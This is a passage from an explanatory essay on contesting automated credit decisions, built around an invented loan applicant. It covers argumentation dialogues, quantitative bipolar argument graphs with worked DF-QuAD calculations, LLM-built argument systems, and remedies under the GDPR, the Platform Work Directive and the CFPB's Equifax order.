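Dignum and colleagues rank perception arguments, which rest on the inputs the system used, as the strongest. Read literally, this favours the lender, because the inputs included the €9,000 but not the proof of repayment. They avoid this result by allowing disputes over wrong inputs. A protocol could state more clearly that a file entry proves what the file records, not what she owes.

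The lender could publish the ranking and let applicants contest it, as Dignum and colleagues suggest. But settling an argument about the ranking may require another ranking, and this could continue indefinitely. To prevent this, the protocol has to give the reviewer the final decision within the lender's procedure, subject to appeal to the outside body.

### What a closed list excludes

A computer can rule on challenges only if it has a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence. Dignum and colleagues think this list could itself be open to challenge and audit. If the lender accepted only factual corrections, the applicant could submit her proof of repayment but not her employer's letter, because the gap in her file is real and the letter corrects no error. The list would then exclude information that the model also leaves out.

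The agreed language can exclude an argument less visibly. If its vocabulary has terms for debt, income and months without work but none for parental leave, an applicant may be allowed to make any type of argument and still be unable to make one about parental leave. The lender should therefore add an open category for arguments that fit nowhere else and send those cases to a person. If many applicants use this category for the same reason, the lender needs to add a term or rule to cover it.

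Language models could let people argue in their own words. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that a language model generate the candidate arguments and a separate formal program determine which are acceptable. It describes current prototypes as feasible but limited to constrained settings. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns that the formal guarantees hold only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. If the language model turned "I was at home with my baby for seven months" into "unemployed for seven months", the program would reason correctly from a false premise and reach the wrong result. A simple precaution is to show the applicant the extracted version in plain words and let her correct it before anyone rules on it.

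### Whether the lender's arguments are the model's reasons

The lender's representative argues for an opaque model's decision and may not know the reasons for it. The arguments in the loan dialogue come from the lender's written norms, but the model may have produced 0.58 for different reasons.

An unfaithful explanation matters little to an applicant who defeats every argument, because the lender has nothing left to support the refusal. It matters more if she loses, because she may have spent the whole dialogue disputing her debts when something else in her file lowered the estimate. This is partly why Leofante and colleagues want explanations to be faithful, so that a challenge addresses what actually affected the decision. They also want explanations to be robust, because a fragile method can give two applicants with nearly the same file very different reasons, which could lead them to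 prepare different cases.

The reviewer can partly check the lender's reasons with what-if queries. If the lender cites the debt but changing the debt barely changes the estimate, the debt probably had little influence on it. The applicant's earlier queries showed that both the debt and the gap mattered, so both reasons pass the check. The queries could still miss an influence that nobody thought to test, so the protocol should let the applicant request queries during the dialogue as well as before it.

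### Unequal skill

A protocol may give both sides the same permitted moves, but one side may be better at choosing among them. A lender takes part in many dialogues and can learn which replies make people give up, while most applicants will take part in only one. There is little evidence on how much this affects results. Dignum and colleagues call for empirical validation of their proposal, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) lists testing in judicial settings among the open challenges for argumentation.

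The conflict between the employer's letter and the payroll record shows how skill could decide a case under the rules of Dignum and colleagues. Suppose the two documents rank as equally strong. The applicant cites the parental-leave exception, and the lender answers with the payroll record. She can no longer establish that she was on leave, so the exception fails. Nothing now opposes the lender's supposition that the gap limit applies, so the refusal follows.

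She could still win by asking why the limit applies to her. The lender would then have to show that she was not on leave, which it could not do because her letter is as strong as its record. The refusal would be overturned on the same evidence. An applicant with a lawyer would probably ask this, while one without might assume that the payroll record had settled the matter.

The reviewer can remove this difference by asking the question whether or not the applicant does. This also applies the burden of proof suggested earlier, under which the lender loses if the reason for the gap remains in doubt. More generally, the reviewer should question every unsupported premise on which a refusal depends before ruling against an applicant who has no adviser.

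## Weighing arguments with numbers

In the loan dialogue, an argument was discarded as soon as a stronger one countered it. Real evidence is often less decisive. An employer's letter may make it likely that parental leave explains a gap but still leave the reviewer with some doubt. Quantitative bipolar argumentation allows for this by giving every argument a number. It is "bipolar" because arguments can support as well as attack each other.

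A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, has four parts:

Q = ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, b⟩

A is the set of arguments, R⁻ lists the attacks and R⁺ the supports. The function b gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. A fixed rule then turns the base scores into final strengths.

### The DF-QuAD rule

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score. For any other argument, the rule first combines the final strengths of its attackers, v₁ to vₙ, into one number:

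F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

It does the same for the supporters. If there are none of either kind, that number is 0. Let vₐ be the combined attack, vₛ the combined support and v₀ the argument's base score. The final strength is then:

| Case | Final strength |
|---|---|
| Support is stronger | v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ) |
| Attack is stronger | v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ) |
| They are equal | v₀ |

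Support raises an argument's score part of the way from its base score to 1, and attack lowers it part of the way to 0. *Dispute resolution in legal mediation with quantitative argumentation* (2024) explains a related rule, QuAD, in which a single attacker lowers an argument's score by an amount proportional to both the attacker's score and the argument's score before the attack.

### The loan case in numbers

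Suppose the lender gives the conclusion "refuse" a base score of 0.5 and refuses whenever its final strength is 0.5 or more. These invented scores measure the strength of arguments and are unrelated to the model's estimate of 0.58 or the lending threshold of 0.65. The lender supports "refuse" with the debt (0.6) and the gap (0.5):

- combined support: 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- refuse: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

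The applicant attacks the debt argument with her receipt for the repayment (0.8) and the gap argument with her evidence of parental leave (0.7):

- debt: 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12
- gap: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15
- combined support: 1 − 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.252
- refuse: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.252 = 0.626

She has answered both of the lender's reasons and the refusal still stands, because nothing attacks "refuse" directly. Even perfect evidence would only reduce both reasons to zero and return the conclusion to 0.5. She also needs a reason to grant the loan, so she adds "my income covers the repayments" (0.6) as a direct attack:

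- refuse: 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.252) = 0.326

The refusal now fails. In the earlier dialogue she won with the two documents alone, because the lender had to produce a reason that survived her reply. Here each of the lender's reasons keeps whatever strength it has left after her reply. It is odd that the debt argument keeps a strength of 0.12, since €5,000 does not exceed a €7,000 limit to any degree. If the reviewer accepts the receipt as proof, the debt argument should come out of the graph. Without the income argument, "Refuse" would then have a strength of 0.575.

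With numerical weights, a strong argument can also make up for a missing one. If she presents the receipt and the income argument but no evidence of leave, "refuse" falls to 0.48 and she gets the loan, even though the seven-month gap alone would have required a refusal under the lender's written norms. A lender with fixed limits should therefore check them separately and use a graph only for reasons it is willing to trade off.

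### How the numbers set the burden of proof

Nobody has to mention a burden of proof for the graph to contain one. With the applicant's two documents and no income argument, the result depends on choices the lender made before she said anything:

| Design | Strength of "refuse" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base score 0.5, refuse at 0.5 or more | 0.626 | Refusal |
| Base score 0.3, refuse at 0.5 or more | 0.476 | Approval |
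| Base score 0.5, refuse at 0.7 or more | 0.626 | Approval |

With a base score of 0.3, the lender has to justify its refusal. At 0.5, with no direct attack in the graph, the applicant has to supply a positive case for lending. Calegari and Sartor suggest extending their model of burdens to different standards of proof, such as the stricter one in criminal law, and a cut-off looks like a numerical version of such a standard. But a cut-off of 0.7 does not mean "70% sure". *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a QBAF to review software-written descriptions of data, warns that its argument strengths are comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities.

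The graph can also undo a burden of proof that the lender has accepted elsewhere. Under the allocation suggested earlier, doubt about the reason for the gap counts in the applicant's favour. But DF-QuAD still gives the gap argument a strength of 0.15 when the reason is in doubt, and this supports the refusal. To respect the allocation, the reviewer would have to remove the gap argument whenever the lender fails to prove that the applicant was not on leave.

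The number of arguments also affects the result. Suppose the lender lists "her debts are high" and "her debts are high for her income" as separate reasons, each scored at 0.6. If the applicant's receipt attacks only one of them, "refuse" has a strength of 0.55 even with her income argument, and she loses. The lender has counted one fact twice, so a reviewer should merge reasons that depend on the same fact, or at least apply the receipt to both.

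Finally, DF-QuAD is only one possible rule. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) also describes quadratic energy, which adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers'. If the result is z, the base score moves towards 1 or 0 by the fraction z² / (1 + z²). The loan arguments with the same base scores give:

| Arguments in the graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
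|---|---|---|
| Debt and gap | 0.900 | 0.774 |
| Receipt and leave added | 0.626 | 0.665 |
| Income added | 0.326 | 0.505 |

If the lender uses quadratic energy instead, it refuses her. Both rules are reasonable, and the choice between them doesn't depend on any fact about the applicant, so the lender has to publish its rule before any case arises.

On some graphs, the calculation never settles. If the employer's letter and a payroll record attack each other and each has a base score of 0.7, repeated calculation under DF-QuAD settles both strengths at about 0.41. If both have a base score of 1, their strengths alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats a strength as undefined when the calculation does not settle. To avoid the problem, it mainly studies graphs without loops, where a single pass is enough.

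### Finding what would reverse a result

An applicant who has lost will want to know what would have changed the result. Yin and colleagues look for changes to the weights on the links between arguments. Each weight is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the strength passing along the link. The "contestability problem" is to find weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength. In their example, a system rates a film at 0.827 and a user thinks it deserves 0.3, so the problem is to find weights that produce a rating of 0.3.

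The first step is to work out which strengths are attainable. Setting every support to 1 and every attack to 0 gives the maximum, and a similar setting gives the minimum. Under the usual rules, every strength in between is also attainable. For the loan graph with the receipt and the leave, the range is 0.5 to 0.90, so no reweighting can defeat the refusal. Adding the income argument lowers the minimum to 0.2.

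Their program reaches a target strength by changing each weight slightly, measuring the effect on the conclusion, and adjusting all the weights in proportion to their effects. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. In the final loan graph, cutting a link's weight from 1 to 0.9 would raise the strength of "refuse" by 0.030 for the income link, 0.020 for the receipt link and 0.015 for the leave link. The applicant can see from this which argument she most needs to defend, and the lender which one to attack.

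The program reached its target in every test. For graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, shaped like those in recommender systems, it took less than 1.5 seconds on average. For denser graphs with up to 904 links, the slowest average was 12.5 seconds. But Yin and colleagues generated all the graphs at random and always set the target at the middle of the attainable range, where a solution was certain to exist. The results also don't show whether people would find the suggested changes useful.

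Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, change base scores instead of links. Someone first specifies which arguments are "mutable" (their base scores may change) and how the conclusions should be ranked, for example "accept" above "reject" in a credit decision. The best explanation is the set of changes that produces this ranking with the smallest total change.

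For the loan graph without the income argument, the smallest change that defeats the refusal is to lower the base score of "refuse" from 0.5 to just under 0.332, which means the lender would have to accept more of the burden. If only the receipt and the leave can be changed, the refusal cannot be defeated.

Kampik and colleagues tested a search program on layered graphs of four shapes, with 100 random graphs of each. The program had to put three or eight final arguments in a required order:

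| Arguments whose base scores could change | Graphs solved, by shape |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 0–3% |
| Intermediate layers only | 24–87% |
| All arguments | 99–100% |

Some failures may have been cases with no solution, and in others the search may have stopped too early. The search always found a solution on graphs built to have one. The shares of 24% and 33% for the intermediate layers came from graphs with eight final arguments, so the problem should be easier when the only choice is between approval and refusal.

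In a layered graph for loans, the first layer would hold the evidence, which is the part an applicant can influence. If she is allowed to change only that layer, the lender's design may leave her no way to win. If the parties are allowed to change every score, either can get any result by changing the conclusion's score directly.

Both methods work backwards from a desired result, so a reviewer cannot use them to decide whether the applicant deserves to win. They are more useful for helping the applicant work out what to prove. A suggestion to raise the score of her leave evidence from 0.7 to 0.9 helps her only if she can get a better document.

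### Arguments written by a language model

Freedman and colleagues use a language model to write the arguments and choose their scores. Their system prompts the model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. It can repeat this step for each of these two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The system also prompts the model to rate its confidence in each argument from 0% to 100%. DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of the claim, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

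They tested this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covered common misconceptions, one required several steps of reasoning and one came from medical exams. They compared the system with asking a model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which the model writes out steps before it answers. These are some of the accuracy figures for the version with one layer of arguments:

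| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to chain of thought. That is fair for the last column, where the model also set the claim's base score. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5 and only the arguments could change its score, accuracy was usually lower, by 11 percentage points for GPT-4o. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the model's own rating of the claim, which appears in the graph as a single unexplained number.

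A lender should not accept that arrangement. If a language model gave "refuse" a base score of 0.9, with no argument in the graph to support it, the applicant's receipt, leave and income together would reduce the score only to 0.587, and she would still lose.

People can correct the graph. In one example, a model wrongly labelled a claim false because it gave an attacking argument a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the faulty reasoning could lower that score to 0.5, changing the label to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument for a claim, or raising that argument's score, never weakens the claim. Doing the same with an argument against the claim never strengthens it.

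This guarantee covers only the direction of any change, so a correction may have no effect. For instance, if the lender scores the gap at 1 and nothing attacks it, the combined support is 1 whatever happens to the debt argument, and the receipt changes nothing. *ARGORA* (2026), another system that builds such graphs with language models, excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1 because extreme values can make the result insensitive to the other arguments. The guarantee also applies to mistaken edits, which move the result as reliably as good ones.

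### Corrections that apply to later cases

In Freedman and colleagues' system, a correction affects only one graph. The next applicant with seven months of parental leave would get a new graph, perhaps with the same mistake. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, a system that builds one general graph for each possible decision and reuses it.

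A language model reads policy documents, lists the available decisions and writes arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a condition, such as an age range. For a new case, the model only extracts the relevant facts from the description. The program removes arguments whose conditions the case does not meet and calculates the strength of what remains with DF-QuAD. Anyone who corrects a score or condition in the general graph changes the result for all later cases to which it applies. (People whom the lender has already refused would still need someone to reopen their cases.)

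Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients, who differed in age, general condition, tumour location, sex and one genetic marker. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. The researchers then measured how often a system's score fell in the range for the correct label:

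| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each treatment directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New argument graph for every patient | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval, eight versions | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

The best version of ArgEval did slightly better than the direct method, and the worst did far worse. Dejl and colleagues attribute this to the shared graph, since any defect in it affects every patient. Versions in which the model scored the treatment itself did especially badly, probably because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient.

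The researchers then corrected a version that matched 80.1% of the labels. For one patient, it had ranked two unsuitable treatments above a suitable one. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about a strong course of radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so that the model would identify when a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, ruled out surgery. The match rate across all patients rose to 87.8%, slightly above every other method that used the same language model.

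This is good evidence that one correction can help many people, but it comes from a single case that the researchers chose and corrected themselves. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so the second correction probably affected an unusually large number of them. The scoring was also lenient because the ranges overlap, so a score of 0.45 counts as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

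To make the equivalent correction, the invented lender would add parental leave to the facts the system extracts, and add an argument that attacks the gap whenever leave explains it. The next applicant would not have to make the point again. But if the lender got the condition wrong, the mistake would affect every later applicant.

### Whether the graph is the system's reasoning

An argument graph can be part of how a decision is made, or it can be added afterwards. The invented lender's model produced 0.58 without a graph. If the lender's staff drew one later, editing it would not change the 0.58. The graph could still be used to organise a review, provided the lender agreed to follow its result.

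In the systems built by Freedman and colleagues and by Dejl and colleagues, the program calculates the result from the graph, so the graph accurately represents that calculation and changing it can change the result. But the graph doesn't show why the language model wrote one argument and omitted another, or why it scored the leave at 0.7. Freedman and colleagues also generated text with some randomness, so a second run on the same case could produce different arguments. A lender that used such a system should store the graph with the decision and review that graph rather than generate a new one.

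In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) present a chat program that attaches an argument map to each of a language model's answers. They acknowledge that the map shows the model's stated reasoning, "not its internal computation". In their example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request that month. The researcher raises the score for having enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, which raises the strength of "accept" from 40% to 52%. The program then instructs the model either to adopt the change or to justify keeping its original map. The model adopts the change and drops an opposing argument, and the strength of "accept" in its new map is 63%.

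A user of Glassbox has less power than a user of the earlier systems, because the language model can reject a user's correction. That may be sensible in a chat, where the user can be wrong, but in a challenge the system under review would be deciding whether to accept the objection.

Current models lose little accuracy when they use QBAF maps instead of chain of thought. Nowak and colleagues compared the two methods for two models on three sets of questions. In five of the six comparisons, the results were within two percentage points of each other, and in the sixth the maps did about five points worse. The researchers still plan to study whether the maps help people find errors.

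*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* proposes linking every argument to the passage of text it came from, so that people can find claims the language model invented. In the loan example, "her debts are high" would link to the €9,000 entry, so the applicant could see which record to dispute.

### Who may edit the scores

Researchers have taken base scores from expert judgement, fixed criteria, users' votes, film critics' ratings and the preferences of a single user (*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, 2026). A single user's preferences suit a film recommendation because only that user needs to like the film. A loan applicant and a lender want opposite results, so neither should make the final decision on the scores.

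Existing tools do not settle who should set the scores. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where users can inspect a graph of arguments and contest mistakes in it. This is useful for exploring a claim, but a loan applicant with the same controls could set the scores of the lender's reasons to zero. In the basic version of *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, the software agent that writes an argument also scores it, though the paper suggests that a separate model could do the scoring. Lending decisions should have more separation than that, because a second model chosen by the lender could be biased in the lender's favour.

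The idea of mutable arguments from Kampik and colleagues provides a way to write down who may change what. For the loan case, a workable division would be:

| Part of the graph | Who may set or change it |
|---|---|
| Calculation rule, cut-off and base score of "refuse" | The lender, in a published policy that applies to everyone |
| Usual scores for types of evidence, such as bank statements | The lender, in the same policy, which applicants and regulators can challenge |
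| New arguments and documents | Either party, during the challenge |
| Score of a disputed document | The reviewer, with written reasons |
| General graph used for later cases | The lender, after testing the change on other files |

The reviewer should not have to defend a score to two decimal places. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) want rankings to stay stable when scores change slightly, but say it is unclear whether existing rules ensure this. A reviewer can check whether the result is stable in one case by trying other plausible scores. Under DF-QuAD, the applicant wins if her income argument scores above 0.252, so a dispute over whether it deserves 0.5 or 0.6 does not affect the outcome. Under quadratic energy, she loses at 0.6 and wins at 0.71. If the lender had chosen that rule, the reviewer would have to examine her income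 and repayments closely and give reasons in words, because the calculation alone could not justify either result.

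## Fixing what follows from a challenge

A ruling in the applicant's favour does her little good if the lender can leave the refusal or the wrong debt in place. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that when a challenge uncovers a mistake, someone must answer for it and there must be a way to compensate the person, but they do not work out how. The lender has to specify in advance what each result obliges it to do:

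| Result | What the lender must do |
|---|---|
| Refusal confirmed | Give written reasons that answer each of her arguments, and tell her where she can appeal |
| Data corrected | Change the record, stop the old figure from returning and tell those who received it |
| Case decided afresh | Have someone new to the case make a new decision on current facts |
| Decision reversed | Offer the loan on terms no worse than those available when it refused her |
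| Compensation due | Pay for the loss that its mistake caused |
| Norm or model changed | Apply the change to later applicants and look for earlier ones it affects |
| Outside body takes over | Hand over the file and carry out any binding ruling |

One challenge can lead to several of these results. A fresh decision can also differ from a reversal if the applicant's circumstances have changed. If she has lost her job since the refusal, the credit directive may forbid the loan even if the lender admits its original mistake. Compensation would then be the main remedy left.

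### Duties at the end of each dialogue

Dignum and colleagues propose a tree of dialogues in which each end point can include the obligations and permissions that follow from that course of argument. They draw on earlier work by Hans Weigand and Frank Dignum on how communication creates norms. An employer who has the authority to demand a task creates an obligation by asking an employee to do it. By the same reasoning, the analyst's ruling obliges the credit manager to act only if the lender has given the analyst the authority to demand that action.

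The end points of the loan dialogue could carry these labels:

| What she proves | Refusal | The lender must | She may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stands at 0.58 | Give reasons | Go to the outside body |
| Repayment only | Stands at 0.63 | Correct the debt, decide again and give new reasons | Challenge the new refusal |
| Leave only | Stands at 0.64 | Record the leave, stop citing the gap and review similar refusals | Send proof of repayment later |
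| Both | Falls at 0.69 | Correct the file, approve the loan and review similar refusals | Claim compensation for any loss |

She loses in three of the four rows, but the lender owes something different in each. A procedure that recorded only "appeal upheld" or "appeal rejected" would miss these differences. She can be right about parental leave and still not get the loan, in which case the lender owes other applicants a review.

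### If only the debt was wrong

Suppose she cannot get a letter from her employer, so the lender corrects only the debt and the estimate rises to 0.63. That is still below the threshold, so she is not yet entitled to the loan. But Freiesleben and colleagues hold that a decision inferred from false information is unwarranted even if the model is flawless. The original refusal was therefore unwarranted, and the lender owes her a new decision as well as a corrected file.

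The new letter should show the debt before and after the correction, withdraw the debt as a reason, and state that the estimate is now 0.63 against a threshold of 0.65. It should name the gap in her employment as the remaining reason. Before sending the letter, the analyst should ask her why she was out of work and what other proof she has, such as a record of parental benefit payments. The letter should also give her the full time limit for a new challenge, because she has never had the chance to answer a refusal based on that gap alone.

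Article 19 of the GDPR requires the lender to pass the correction on to anyone to whom it disclosed the wrong figure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the figure came from a credit agency, the lender should tell the agency too, or other lenders will keep receiving the wrong figure.

### Compensation when two mistakes overlap

A reversal does not prove that the lender broke the law, since the lender may have had no way of knowing about the leave. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can claim compensation if she shows that a breach of the regulation, such as a failure to keep her data accurate, caused her damage. If she borrowed the €15,000 elsewhere at a rate three percentage points higher, she would pay up to €450 in extra interest in the first year.

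The lender could reply that the wrong debt made no difference, because it would have refused her over the gap anyway. It could say the same about the gap, because with the wrong debt still in the file the estimate would have been 0.64. Each mistake was enough for a refusal, so neither, taken separately, seems to have caused her loss. If a credit agency supplied the debt figure and the lender mishandled the leave, each company could blame the other. The lender's policy should therefore be to consider what would have happened without any of the mistakes. Here, she would have been approved at 0.69, so the lender should pay her and recover the agency's share under their contract.

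### Changing a model after one successful challenge

The redress method, R, in the scheme of Leofante and colleagues is easy to picture when a model consists of written rules. In their example of a model that refuses anyone who has taken a career break, R could revise the definition of continuous employment to allow breaks for training or parental leave:

employed(a) and every break(a) was for training or parental leave → continuous_employment(a)

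An applicant with no breaks still qualifies, and so does one whose only break was parental leave. A model trained on data has no such line to edit. Leofante and colleagues accept that redress may then involve retraining the model or fine-tuning it, which means training the existing model further. A lender could also keep the model as it is and change the process around it.

An exception layer is software that intervenes before or after the model runs. Here it would set the gap to zero months whenever an applicant proves parental leave. The lender could install it quickly and remove it if it caused trouble. But the model could still penalise the next parent through other data, such as months without a salary payment. Exceptions also accumulate, and an old one may silently stop working if a new version of the model uses different fields.

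Changing a general rule can be simpler. The lender could raise its gap limit from six months to twelve, and nobody would have to prove anything. But this would also help people who had been unemployed for ten months, and it wouldn't help a parent who took fourteen months of leave. It also wouldn't change the model's estimate, which would still count the gap.

Retraining could in principle enable the model to distinguish leave from unemployment, but the lender would first need repayment records that separate the two, and it has none. It also doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. One corrected case among thousands would probably change little, while retraining could shift everyone's estimate and push some applicants from 0.66 to 0.64. Since equally good models give different results for this applicant, a retrained model might approve her by chance and refuse the next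 parent.

Some methods change a trained model more selectively. Leofante and colleagues describe FIND, which shows people the words associated with individual neurons in a text classifier. People can disable the neurons they object to, and fine-tuning then adapts the classifier to work without them. This requires access to the model's internals, which the vendor has but applicants lack. It also would not solve the leave problem, because disabling the neurons that detect gaps would hide unemployment as well.

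If the lender uses an argument graph, it has to choose which number to change. Yin and colleagues treat an argument's base score as the initial belief in it and the weight on a link as its relevance. Nobody disputes the seven-month gap, so lowering its base score would be the wrong correction. Setting the weight on the link from the gap to "refuse" to zero would treat the gap as true but irrelevant. If the lender uses the same graph for every applicant, that weight would have to depend on proof of leave, or gaps would stop counting for everyone.

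The most practical option for this lender is to add the exception now and start recording the reasons for gaps. It can consider retraining once enough of the new loans have been repaid or defaulted, which may take years.

### Other people refused for the same reason

Dignum and colleagues connect appeals with local changes and audits with global ones. The parental-leave argument does not fit this division neatly, because one applicant raises it in an appeal but it applies to everyone with a similar gap. Dignum and colleagues leave open how a successful appeal should create new norms. A workable rule is that whenever a reviewer accepts a ground that could apply to other cases, the lender must audit its other decisions for the same fault.

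The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, specifies some of what must follow from a challenge. Member states had to bring it into national law by 2 December 2026. If a platform's decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which can include modifying the automated system or no longer using it. These duties are much more specific than the rules on loans, but the duty to prevent repetition does not expressly require the platform to reopen past cases.

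The loan applicant's lender cannot search its files for parental leave because it never recorded who took leave. It could rerun old refusals with the gap removed and write to everyone whose estimate then passes 0.65. But this would have missed the applicant, whose original file also has the wrong debt and so scores only 0.64 without the gap. It would be safer to write to everyone the lender refused who had a gap of more than six months. The letter should include the main figures in the person's file, ask the reason for the gap and offer a new decision. Some of those who took leave will still fail because of their debts or income.

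The ruling should also guide later reviewers. *Beyond Explanation* recommends systems of precedent to remedy unbounded discretion. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. In such a register, the lender could record, without naming the applicant, that parental leave does not count towards the gap limit. Correcting the applicant's debt figure would set no precedent, since it concerns only her file.

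A lender can avoid setting a precedent by granting the loan as a "gesture of goodwill" before the analyst rules. The procedure should therefore require a published entry whenever the lender concedes on a general ground. Precedents can also spread mistakes, so later reviewers should be free to depart from a precedent if they explain why, and the outside body should be able to overrule it.

### Corrections that did not last

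A credit reporting agency can accept a correction and later undo it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax, one of the three large American agencies, deleted entries after people disputed them and later allowed some back into those people's files. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and had to pay a $15 million penalty.

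Equifax usually hid a deleted entry and kept a trace of it, so that its software could block the entry if a creditor sent it again. In some cases it erased the entry and had nothing to compare with new submissions. Even with a trace, the block worked only if certain fields matched exactly or nearly. A debt could therefore return when its owner sold it to a new collector. Some creditors could also overwrite corrected information by sending a batch of data.

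People who complained again could end up worse off. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the further disputes frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no code for complaints that a deleted error had come back, so it treated them as first-time disputes. Equifax knew internally that it could not identify people reporting this problem, but it did not commit the resources to fix it.

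Equifax's hidden traces were a kind of exception layer, and they failed as such layers tend to, because the underlying data kept arriving and the exceptions did not always match it. The lender in the example should store the €5,000 figure with its date and proof, and identify the debt by more than the creditor's name. If a supplier sends €9,000 again, the software should not use that figure until someone has checked it. Scores calculated from wrong data need correcting too. The CFPB found that, because of coding errors, Equifax had sent lenders wrong credit scores for several hundred thousand people.

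### Deadlines, interim protection and further appeal

An American credit reporting agency usually has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during the investigation. It then has five business days to report the result. The Platform Work Directive gives a platform two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply to a worker's request for review. It also requires correction within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". Read literally, this deadline can pass before the worker has asked for a review. A lender should count its time for correction from the ruling on the challenge.

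Abiri wants short, public deadlines and says that silence should not count as a denial. In lending, silence cannot count as approval either, because the lender must first find that the applicant is likely to repay. If the lender misses its deadline, the applicant should be able to go straight to the outside body, which could order a decision by a fixed date.

A deadline also has to cover telling the person the result accurately. Equifax told about 250,000 people that an investigation was still in progress when it had already finished. In some letters, Equifax said both that it had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item.

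The lender must also decide what happens while a challenge is pending. An agency that stops someone's benefit or a platform that suspends a driver's account can often restore the benefit or account until it rules. A refused loan applicant has nothing to restore, but the lender can keep her application open and hold the interest rate it would have offered. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, she can also require the lender to restrict its use of the disputed debt figure while it checks whether the figure is accurate. American law protects victims of identity theft faster. A credit reporting agency must generally block the entries they identify within four business days of receiving an identity theft report and the other required proof.

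The Platform Work Directive requires access to impartial dispute resolution for a further appeal and protects workers from retaliation for complaining. Abiri adds that the company should not control which cases an outside reviewer may hear or which records the reviewer may see. A lender that followed both would give the outside reviewer the applicant's whole file and keep her complaint out of any later credit assessment.

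### Human judgment only on appeal

In the loan case, a person studies the file only after the applicant has challenged the refusal. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) defends this design in general, with most of its examples from medicine. An algorithm decides every case, and people review only those that someone appeals. This costs less than checking everything, and the person affected can supply facts that a routine check would overlook. It also keeps people out of the many cases where they might make a good decision worse, since human judges tend to be less consistent than algorithms.

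Psychologists call a rare but decisive fact a "broken-leg cue". An algorithm may correctly predict that a professor usually goes to the cinema, but be wrong on the day she has a broken leg. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a kidney patient in Hawaii, whose distance from most donors might justify an exception. Appeals are a good way to handle facts like these, which are too rare to build into a model. Parental leave, however, is common enough that the lender should ask about it on the application form.

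They also borrow the concept of a standard of review from appeal courts, which consider some questions afresh and overturn other findings only for clear error. A reviewer could defer to an algorithm on accuracy, where it may be better than people, and consider questions of fairness afresh. For the loan, the analyst might defer to the model's estimate if the file is correct, but should decide independently how to treat the leave. The analyst should not defer on the debt figure, because the model did not check it.

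The design's main weakness is that many people never appeal. Cohen and colleagues suggest free "appeal assistants" and even a reward for winning, but they also suggest limiting the number of appeals through fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. A lender in the EU has little room to impose these limits, because the credit directive gives a refused applicant a right to a review and the GDPR generally makes requests to contest a decision free of charge. Appeals also reveal only wrongful refusals, since people whom the lender wrongly approved have no reason to complain.

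For some decisions, an appeal comes too late. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, presumably because the worker may lose income from that day. Someone who needs a loan to avoid eviction is in a similar position.

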